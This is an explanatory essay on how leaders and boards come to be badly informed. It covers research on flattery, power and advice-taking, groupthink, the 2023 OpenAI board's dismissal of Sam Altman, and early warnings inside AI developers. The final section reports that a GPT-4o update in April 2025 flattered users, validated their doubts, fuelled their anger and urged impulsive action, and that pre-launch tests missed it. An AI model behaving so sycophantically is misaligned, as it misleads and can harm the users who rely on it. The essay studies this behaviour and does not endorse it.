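The researchers ran a second survey in 2002, with 224 chief executives, but only to check the questions about flattery, not to repeat the whole chain. The study also doesn't show that every unchanged strategy needed changing. Persistence can be right, and a leader who drops a sound plan after one bad year isn't showing good judgement.

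### Powerful people take less advice

Experiments can establish cause more firmly. The ones that bear most directly on this question gave people a feeling of power instead of flattering them, so they test a neighbouring claim, that people who feel more confident listen less. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, ran two such experiments and two studies without random assignment. (Morrison is the same researcher who, with Milliken, described organisational silence.)

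In one experiment, 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each held. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group listed their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The participants didn't know that the estimates they saw were the correct answers, rounded to the nearest dollar.

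The researchers measured the weight on advice, which is how far someone moves towards the adviser as a share of the distance between them:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (adviser's answer − first answer).

If you first estimate $40, the adviser says $60 and you settle on $45, you have given the advice a weight of 0.25. The high-power group gave advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the low-power group and 0.26 for the control group. Remembering power for a couple of minutes therefore cut the weight by almost a third compared with remembering powerlessness. The high-power group was also more confident in its first answers, although those answers were no more accurate.

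To see what this costs, suppose a leader and her adviser are equally good, each with an error variance of 1, and that their errors have a correlation r. If she gives the advice a weight w, the error variance of her final answer is

(1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)r.

| Weight on advice | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.19 (high power) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
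| 0.28 (low power) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Even the low-power group took too little advice by this standard. Feeling powerful harms a leader's judgement most when her adviser's errors are independent of her own. If her advisers share her mistakes, she loses almost nothing by ignoring them, which may be one reason ignoring advisers can feel harmless.

Leaders may often know more than the people advising them, and when they do, they should discount the advice. If their errors are independent, a weight of 0.19 on the advice is right when the adviser's error variance is about four times the leader's (0.81 / 0.19). But the participants in the high-power group had no such advantage, because the experimenters had put them there at random.

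See and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 students who estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities. This time the advice came from real students and was sometimes poor. The high-power group again gave it less weight (0.19) than the low-power group did (0.25), and its final answers were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748. Chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, so the evidence that power makes people less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it makes them listen less. Offering half of the students a chance to win a gift card for accuracy made no detectable difference.

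The effect looks weaker at work. The same researchers asked 208 people who were about to start a business degree how much power they had in their jobs, and asked roughly four of each person's coworkers how open that person was to advice. The unadjusted correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. After adjustments, including one for whether coworkers considered the person a good leader, it was −0.12 and statistically significant. Coworkers tended to see people who took advice as good leaders (a correlation of 0.57), but liking a colleague could raise both ratings.

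### Experts get no special treatment

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, ran four experiments on how feeling powerful affects people's use of advice. In the first, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs and earned a dollar for each guess within 10 pounds. Those who felt more powerful again used less advice. Later experiments varied the adviser's expertise. People with little or no feeling of power relied more on experts than on novices, as they should, but people who felt powerful discounted both equally.

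Tost and colleagues explain this by rivalry. An expert has something the powerful person needs, which shifts some of the power to the expert, and the powerful person responds by trying to prove that he was right. In their last experiment, they got powerful participants to feel cooperative towards the adviser, and these participants did give experts more weight than novices. If that carries over to companies, a safety specialist might get a better hearing as a partner in the launch than as an examiner brought in at the end, though she could lose some of her independence.

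The two papers support each other, but they share a method, since both had participants write about an experience of power. One reason to rely more on See and colleagues is that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an inquiry concluded that she had manipulated data in other papers, which she denies.

Earlier research gave some reason to expect the opposite result. Powerful people are often better at concentrating on information that serves their goals, and See and colleagues considered whether this would make them take more advice. It didn't in these estimation tasks, but it might when a leader badly wants to be right and knows that the adviser can help.

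### Flattery can rebound

Flattery seems to help the flatterer and mislead the leader, but it also affects the staff who witness it. People notice flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else, so staff watching a meeting may see what the chief executive misses. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) found that leaders who appeared to fall for flattery struck observers as naive and lost standing with them. A leader who promotes her admirers may therefore lose standing with everyone else, and an employee who already doubts that she can tell praise from information has one more reason not to bring her bad news.

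Flatterers don't necessarily stay loyal, either. In 2017 Keeves, Westphal and McDonald reported in *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* that managers who ingratiated themselves with their chief executive tended to grow resentful of him or her, and that resentful managers were more likely to undermine the chief executive when talking to journalists. A leader who takes compliments as a sign of support could badly misjudge who supports her.

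Neither result contradicts Park and colleagues. Flattery can inflate a leader's opinion of herself while lowering other people's opinion of her, and the 2001 survey measured the gap between the two.

### Would the results hold at AI companies?

The survey could not have included the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, which did not exist in January 2001, and the experiments used students and members of an online panel. These studies didn't test several things that affect whether their results apply to the people who run AI developers.

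The head of a leading AI developer can offer things people want, such as jobs, investment opportunities and early access to models, which should attract at least as much flattery as a seat on a prestigious board. The slow and ambiguous feedback on AI strategy probably matters too. Park and colleagues argue that flattery influences leaders most when they lack clear, objective information about their own performance, and a chief executive who commits to a research direction may wait years for that information. In the meantime, she has her colleagues' opinions and, increasingly, those of a chatbot that may also flatter her.

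The condition that may not hold for an AI developer is poor results. The survey looked at how executives responded when their companies fell behind competitors on profits and share prices. A developer with fast-growing revenue may get no such signal even if its safety work is failing, so the study doesn't directly show whether a flattered leader would release a dangerous model. Its findings would apply to that decision only if overconfidence about business strategy extended to technical risk. It might, given how powerful people treated experts in the laboratory, but the task there was guessing a stranger's weight, which is very different from judging whether a model can hack into a bank.

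Nationality may also matter. Park and colleagues sampled only American companies, and they note that psychologists disagree about whether people in China and Japan are as prone to overrate themselves as Americans are. Executives there might hear more praise for building consensus than for brilliant strategy, and become overconfident about their ability to build consensus.

The head of the insurer is a much closer match. If she runs a listed American company, she is the sort of person the researchers surveyed, and the cost of a failed AI programme will show up in the company's accounts. Suppose the AI assistant has raised costs for two years without speeding up claims. Based on the survey, we would expect her to stick with the plan for longer the more her fellow chief executives had admired it.

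## How does a whole leadership group come to share the same mistake?

The insurer's finance director, its board or the chief executive's friends who run other companies could tell her that the AI programme isn't working. If none of them does, they may be afraid or trying to flatter her, but they may also sincerely agree with her. She may have chosen advisers who think as she does, they may not discuss facts that only one of them knows, or they may all prefer not to know.

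### Asking friends when results are poor

McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, studied whom chief executives consult outside the company when it is doing badly. (Westphal also worked on the flattery survey.) In January 1999 they wrote to the heads of 600 companies, picked at random from the *Forbes* index of the largest industrial and service firms. Of these, 253 (42%) replied, and the analysis covers 241. Each chief executive listed the senior managers at other companies they had asked for advice on strategy in the past year, how often they had asked, and whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. The researchers also heard from 605 of the people named, whose accounts closely matched those of the chief executives.

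The average chief executive had sought such advice about nine times. Of these consultations, 74% were with friends, 75% were with people in the same industry, and 59% were with people who had risen through the same kind of job.

When the ratio of a company's stock-market value to the value in its accounts was low for its industry, its chief executive consulted friends and people in the same industry more often and others less often, without seeking more advice overall. The shift was modest. Calculating from the published coefficients, one standard deviation of worse performance corresponds to about 11% more consultations with friends and 10% fewer with non-friends, which raises the friends' share from 74% to about 78%. The same calculation for people in the same industry gives a rise from 75% to about 83%.

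The more a chief executive had relied on friends for advice, the less the company changed its range of products over the next two years (a correlation of −0.27) or its spread across countries (−0.20). Advice from people who were not friends was correlated with more change in both (0.18 and 0.22). Friends' advice was more strongly linked to a lack of change when results had been poor, and poorly performing companies whose chief executives relied on friends tended to do worse three or four years later.

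McDonald and Westphal think that poor results make chief executives unsure of their beliefs, and that friends restore their confidence. But the survey counted conversations and did not record what anyone said in them. A chief executive who had already decided to stick to the plan might have preferred friendly company. The friends may also have sincerely advised patience, although the later results suggest this was often bad advice.

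Chief executives relied on friends more when their boards were more independent, measured by whether somebody else chaired the board and how few of the outside directors had joined since the chief executive took over. Perhaps a demanding board makes reassurance more welcome. McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle*, nevertheless found that corporate governance affects performance partly through the advice chief executives seek. Consulting colleagues inside the company may not help either. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a study in which the heads of struggling firms consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

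Similar advisers tend to make similar errors, so consulting more of them adds fewer independent opinions than it seems to. They may also trust one another too much. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which some groups' first answers were, on average, wrong in the same direction. Members of groups with a stronger shared bias made larger errors later and earned less. They also gave more weight to one another's answers, but a participant's own bias did not have this effect. People may take agreement as confirmation even when they all started from the same mistake.

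### Meetings that leave out what matters

Even advisers who know different things can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose three directors of the insurer must choose between two suppliers of AI software, and every fact about the suppliers matters equally. The table follows the hidden-profile pattern described in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
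| All the facts | 6 merits, 3 faults | 3 merits, 6 faults |
| Facts that all three directors know | 3 faults | 3 merits |
| Facts that only one director knows | 2 merits for each director | 2 faults for each director |
| What each director sees | 2 merits, 3 faults | 3 merits, 2 faults |

Asking directors separately normally stops them from copying one another, but if all three prefer supplier B when A is clearly better, their leader still gets three honest votes for the wrong supplier. Giving more weight to confident votes doesn't help either. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people all know the same two facts against a suspect, and each also knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. Each would vote guilty, although between them they know three facts for innocence and only two for guilt.

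The directors could find the right answer by pooling only a few facts. If one director mentioned three of the four facts that only he knows, the other two should switch to A.

The psychologists Stasser and Titus gave groups problems of this kind in 1985, and proposed that discussion favours shared facts because more people can bring them up. Suppose each director has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that all three know then has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. With eight directors, the shared fact's chance rises to 94% and the other's stays at 30%, so inviting more people to the meeting can add repetition without adding information. In experiments, larger groups typically talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts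 effective information processing*.

The same paper cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the facts. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each characteristic a numerical rating and paid participants for choosing the best job candidate, to reduce the chance that they would pick the "wrong" one out of personal taste. The groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

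Failure to mention facts can't be the whole explanation. In the example with three directors, each would hear enough new facts to change his mind about 45% of the time, if he gave them their proper weight. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants studied partial information about job candidates and then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever identified the best candidate. The researchers concluded that people judge new facts in the light of the preference they already have. A director who arrived favouring supplier B may hear that A is more accurate and decide that accuracy isn't so important.

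These experiments show how badly groups handle hidden profiles, but not how often executives face one. The researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones were misleading. In an ordinary meeting, the facts everyone knows may well point to the right decision, and then repeating them does little harm. Groups may also do better when they believe a problem has a provable answer, an idea that *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested with students solving a murder mystery. A decision about how much risk to accept from a new AI model seldom seems to have a provable answer.

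### When nobody wants to know

A group can also have all the facts on the table and still ignore them. Janis blamed the close group's wish to agree, which he called groupthink. He studied American foreign-policy decisions, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam war, and also the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully. In the disasters he identified eight symptoms:

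- a feeling of invulnerability
- explaining away warnings together
- certainty that the group is morally right
- stereotyped views of outsiders
- pressure on dissenters
- self-censorship
- an illusion that everyone agrees
- "mindguards", members who take it upon themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information.

The main criticism is that Janis chose decisions he already knew had failed. Pressure on dissenters is easy to find in the history of a disaster, because historians go looking for it. To show that it caused the disaster, he would have needed to know how often groups with the same symptoms made good decisions. Later researchers also disputed his account of the episodes, and laboratory experiments have given the theory mixed support. A laboratory can't easily reproduce a cabinet that has worked together for years, so weak results there don't refute Janis, but the evidence for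 his theory still comes largely from a few famous cases. The symptoms he listed are useful warning signs, but a group that has them isn't necessarily wrong.

The economist Roland Bénabou proposed a more precise mechanism. In the model that Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, set out, everybody receives the same bad news, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague. Each person's later return from a joint project is

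θ × (α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others).

Effort is 1 if a person carries on with the project and 0 if he stops. θ (theta) is the value of the project, which is high if the project is sound and may be negative if it isn't. α (alpha) is the share of a person's return that depends on his own effort. Carrying on has an immediate cost. While people wait for the return, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect it to be, which gives them a reason to explain bad news away.

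Suppose five executives each have an α of 0.2. If they all carry on, each eventually gains 10 from a sound project or loses 10 from an unsound one. At first the project had an 80% chance of being sound, but they have now received news that it isn't. The effort of carrying on lowers each executive's payoff by 1, and hope or dread is worth a quarter of the return they expect.

| One executive's choice | If the other four stop | If the other four carry on |
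|---|---|---|
| Face the news and stop | 0 | −8 later, −2 in dread: total −10 |
| Explain it away and carry on | −1 in effort, −2 later, +2.5 in hope: total −0.5 | −1 in effort, −10 later, +1.5 in hope: total −9.5 |

If the others stop, it is better to face the news. If they carry on, they will cost the executive 8 whatever he believes, and facing the news means dreading that loss as well. He does slightly better by joining them. (His hope is worth less in that case because he knows that he belongs to a group that always explains bad news away. The absence of remembered bad news tells him nothing, so he is back to thinking that the project has an 80% chance of being sound.)

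A group of five would therefore stay all realists or all deniers, even though the deniers each end up at −9.5 instead of 0. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only when other people's persistence makes a bad outcome worse. If the project would still do some good in the bad case, colleagues who carry on make the news less painful, so people have less reason to deny it. Optimism may be useful for morale in a sales team during a mild recession, but it can ruin everyone at a bank that keeps buying risky loans.

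Denial becomes more likely when people share a fate and can't easily leave. Bénabou mentions that employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never sold it, though they could have at nearly any point. An AI developer's staff may have much of their wealth in its shares, which would give them a similar reason not to dwell on bad news.

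In a hierarchy, denial tends to spread downwards, because a manager's mistakes can put a worker out of a job, while the worker's mistakes do the manager little harm. Prendergast's yes-men knowingly slant their reports, whereas Bénabou's subordinates come to believe what their leader believes, so promising not to punish them wouldn't reveal any hidden doubts. Bénabou's model also predicts that, before any bad news arrives, a group can welcome rules that protect dissenters, and then refuse to listen to the dissenters when the news comes.

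Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of denial at the level of a whole firm or market. Some of his best evidence comes from the American housing bubble. Middle managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed in the housing market. But these managers spent their days with other people in the mortgage business, so we can't tell from this finding whether the cause was a wish not to know or a narrow circle of advisers.

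### Do AI's leaders live in an echo chamber?

Critics often accuse boards and technology leaders of groupthink without showing how their decisions went wrong. The column in Corporate Board Member calls groupthink the "No. 1 board disease" but gives no estimate of how common it is. It also counts five chatbots' different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions as groupthink, although such disagreement is nearly the reverse of groupthink.

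Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025) provides better evidence. Its reporter spoke to about 20 members of private chats among technology executives, investors and writers. Sriram Krishnan, then a consultant, started one called "Build" in spring 2020 with a dozen of Silicon Valley's elite. Within a year he had launched dozens more, including some about AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was the most active figure across the network. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a writer in one of the chats, said an outsider would "think everyone was arriving at conclusions independently". A leader who reads the same opinion from several members of a chat may likewise assume that each reached it separately.

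Some members described pressure to conform. Richard Hanania, an academic who had set up a chat for Andreessen, came to see it as a "vehicle for groupthink" and left in 2023, although a friend of Andreessen's said Hanania's own politics had changed. Another participant described writers "bending to the tastes" of the powerful, which sounds like ingratiation.

The chats also contained plenty of argument. In a group of 300 called Chatham House, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, told the investor Balaji Srinivasan that his views on China were "insane". Mark Cuban, a Democratic billionaire, regularly argued with conservatives there. The group's founder had wanted an alternative to filter-bubble chats. But some members disliked the disagreement. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, called the group worthless and asked for a new one "with just smart people".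 Three other members soon left. That looks a little like the narrowing of advice that McDonald and Westphal measured, although the quarrel was about Donald Trump, not AI.

By the time of the report, Krishnan was also at the White House, as senior policy adviser for AI, so two people who advised the American government on AI belonged to these circles. Their membership doesn't show what they said to the president or whom else he consulted. Most of the conversations Semafor describes were about politics, many of the messages had disappeared, and Semafor doesn't place the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the chats. The report is good evidence that influential people in technology form opinions together. The further claim that the leaders of AI developers reinforce one another's mistakes about AI rests here on impression.

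Those leaders do disagree in public. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, while ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. This disagreement is hard to reconcile with a completely closed echo chamber, but a narrower one is still possible, because people can disagree about speed while sharing an assumption about, say, how well their safety tests work.

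Denial could also spread between competing companies if each company's haste makes an accident worse for all of them, because the race would then meet Bénabou's condition. But a chief executive who expects rivals to press on whatever he does may press on too, even if he sees the danger accurately. He would behave like an executive in denial, but if both wrote down their private estimates of the risk, his would be higher.

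## What was OpenAI's board told before it dismissed Sam Altman?

A board depends on its chief executive for information. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four days later the company agreed to take him back. The directors had decided that they could not trust Altman, their main source. Much of the information they relied on instead came from one of his subordinates, and they did not check it thoroughly.

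Most of the detail became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, filed against the company and Altman in 2024. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars and Altman's removal. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of his AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The witnesses testified under oath, but each side's lawyers asked questions that suited their case, and the jury saw some of the most important witnesses only in recorded excerpts. Some witnesses also had money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, held a share of the company worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

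### A board with a mission and no shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 it was a large business, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it and had a duty to its original mission of building AI safely for the benefit of humanity (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors oversee the staff instead of managing them. One of the directors' most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra, but this part of his testimony is uncontroversial.

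OpenAI's directors had to judge whether the company was serving its mission. They had no measure of this comparable to the profits and share price that directors of an ordinary company can check. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that OpenAI's structure only worked if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran the company, while McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner were independent directors. Sutskever said he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley that year, and saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. The independent directors therefore had few chances to pick up information informally.

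### What the directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board beforehand. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern". Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

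The disagreement is about how much the omission mattered. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, later replied that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. If Altman also considered it a minor release, he may have seen nothing to report. A board could still reasonably want to hear about such decisions, but the omission alone does not show that he meant to deceive anyone.

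Two other complaints are about what Altman told the directors or failed to tell them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told the board in winter 2022 that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it.

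The directors could more easily check another alleged falsehood. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2024) that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner to leave, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The two directors could check this by talking to each other, since McCauley knew what she wanted and the other director knew what Altman had said.

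Sutskever, like Altman, objected to Toner's paper. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported removing her from the board. He later voted with her to dismiss Altman.

### Two disputes about safety reviews

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about the release. TechCrunch lists it among the warning signs that led to his dismissal.

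Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department. She heard Altman's claim directly, but he could have misunderstood the lawyers rather than lied about them.

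| | GPT-4 in India | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Microsoft released a model before its safety review | Altman wrongly said that lawyers had exempted a model from review |
| Witness | Campbell | Murati |
| Person or group left without accurate information | OpenAI's board | Murati |
| What the allegation leaves open | Why Altman did not tell the board | Whether the model went through the review in the end |

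Some reports merge the two stories. In *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley describes Altman's false statement about the lawyers as concerning GPT-4 Turbo's "launch in India". Campbell testified about a release by Microsoft and did not confirm what Murati said about Altman, but merging the stories makes it seem as if she did.

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, went further than Murati had by asking Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer replied that no board should accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, but he had no knowledge of his own about whether it had happened.

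McCauley's complaint was broader than any one of these incidents. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. She said that Altman had resisted oversight, that senior staff had brought their own concerns to the board, and that others in the company were copying his dishonesty. The directors could no longer be confident that they knew enough to make decisions.

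### Sutskever's 52-page memo

The directors' other evidence came from inside the company. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he talked to the independent directors in autumn 2023, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

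In an October 2025 deposition, reproduced in part as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever described how he had put the document together. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the claims. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not check with Brockman.

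He did not speak to Kwon about the safety review either. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through it or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, although he had thought at the time that he did.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about other people named in the memo. He had not talked to Diane Yoon, who was present at some of the meetings he described, and as far as he knew, nobody on the board had talked to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. He had suggested that the directors might want to speak to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether they had. Sutskever's explanation for leaving these people alone was "It didn't occur to me."

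Sutskever still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation". He called the board's process rushed and blamed this on its inexperience. These answers helped OpenAI, whose lawyer was asking the questions and which he thought was probably paying his legal fees. But they were also admissions about his own work, and he did not withdraw his criticism of Altman. Some of that criticism was first-hand, since he said Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

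Murati later confirmed some of her complaints under oath, saying that Altman had undermined her, set executives against one another, and was "not always" candid with her. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she had also written down many of her criticisms of his management in September 2022, over a year before the dismissal, and had apparently shared them with him. What she told the board may be true even though the directors did not check it, but Kwon could have confirmed or denied her most serious allegation in a few minutes, and they would then have had a second witness.

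The directors may also have counted Murati's evidence twice. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the board were a significant factor in the decision. The independent directors therefore heard from her directly and again through Sutskever's screenshots, which added little as a second opinion. The directors had better evidence about Altman's candour with the board than about his treatment of his executives, because they knew first-hand what he had told them.

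### The staff letter

On 16 November D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the document that dismissed Altman. They made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". Within days, more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire everyone. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. The directors brought Altman back, and most of those who had removed him left the board.

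The letter showed that the company might collapse without Altman, but it was weak evidence of whether employees thought he was honest. Campbell signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati wanted him back because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", although she stood by her complaints about him. Employees also had a financial reason to want stability, since the company was then arranging for them to sell some of their shares.

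Most employees knew very little about the board's reasons. The announcement gave no examples, and Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own part in the decision. The directors had kept their discussions secret so that Altman could not stop them, which left few people to defend the decision after they dismissed him. Murati herself said that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

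The directors' duty to the mission made it even harder to agree with the staff. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

### Altman's reply, the review and the verdict

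Altman denied at the trial that the board had fired him for lying. He attributed the dispute to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, Piedmont Exedra reported. He also doubted that candour "was the full reason" for his dismissal, and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning, according to Daily Journal. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had given little explanation, Quartz (2026) reported.

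In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024, but not the report itself. By this account, WilmerHale concluded that:

- a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, which did not arise from concerns about product safety or security
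- the old board had acted within its powers, but without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Both sides can find support in WilmerHale's findings. The firm also found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons in the announcement about Altman's lack of candour. That confirms why the directors acted, but OpenAI does not say in its summary whether he had misled them. The finding about safety fits what Toner had already told the *Wall Street Journal*, that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. Trust and safety are hard to separate completely, because several of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews.

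WilmerHale worked for a board committee that had to decide whether to keep Altman, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). Still, WilmerHale had evidence from far more documents and witnesses than the old board had when it dismissed Altman.

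The trial also did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Even a ruling on that question, which was the focus of Musk's case, might not have established whether Altman misled the board. Bloomberg Law reported that the dispute was heading for an appeal.

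### What a few discovered errors can tell a board

Toner testified that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than any single event. That can be sound reasoning, depending on how they found the examples. Suppose 5% of what a chief executive tells his board is wrong, perhaps through honest mistakes, and the errors are independent. If the directors happen to learn the truth about four of his statements, there is about a 19% chance that at least one is wrong, but only a 1.4% chance that at least two are. Several errors among a few chance discoveries would therefore be a serious warning, even if each had an innocent explanation.

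Someone who instead searches 400 statements for errors can expect to find about 20 at the same 5% rate, enough to fill a long memo. The directors asked Sutskever for screenshots that supported his concerns, so they could not judge how often Altman was truthful from the number of examples he collected. Toner's discovery of ChatGPT on Twitter was closer to a random check, although people also remember being let down better than they remember times when nothing went wrong.

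A board that relies only on the chief executive for information may not notice a problem until it already distrusts him, and by then checking is difficult. He can explain away an error if the directors ask him about it, and subordinates they question in secret may have grievances or fear for their jobs. Closer questioning may also make him share less, a problem economists have modelled. OpenAI's new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024. This gives employees another way to reach the board, but an anonymous claim can be even harder to verify than one from Murati.

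Regular access to records would have helped the old board more. If the Deployment Safety Board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they could have found out how many of the GPT-4 enhancements had been approved without having to judge Altman's character or ask an employee to inform on him.

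## What became of the early warnings inside AI developers?

OpenAI's directors lacked information that people lower down in the company had. The same problem appears in some decisions about AI models themselves. In four episodes at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, someone inside the company knew something that might have changed a decision, and enough has since become public to trace that information at least part of the way up the company.

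### A model that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

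Before launch, the update generally did well on automated tests of things like maths, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But when experienced model designers at OpenAI spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check", some said that it felt slightly off. They didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

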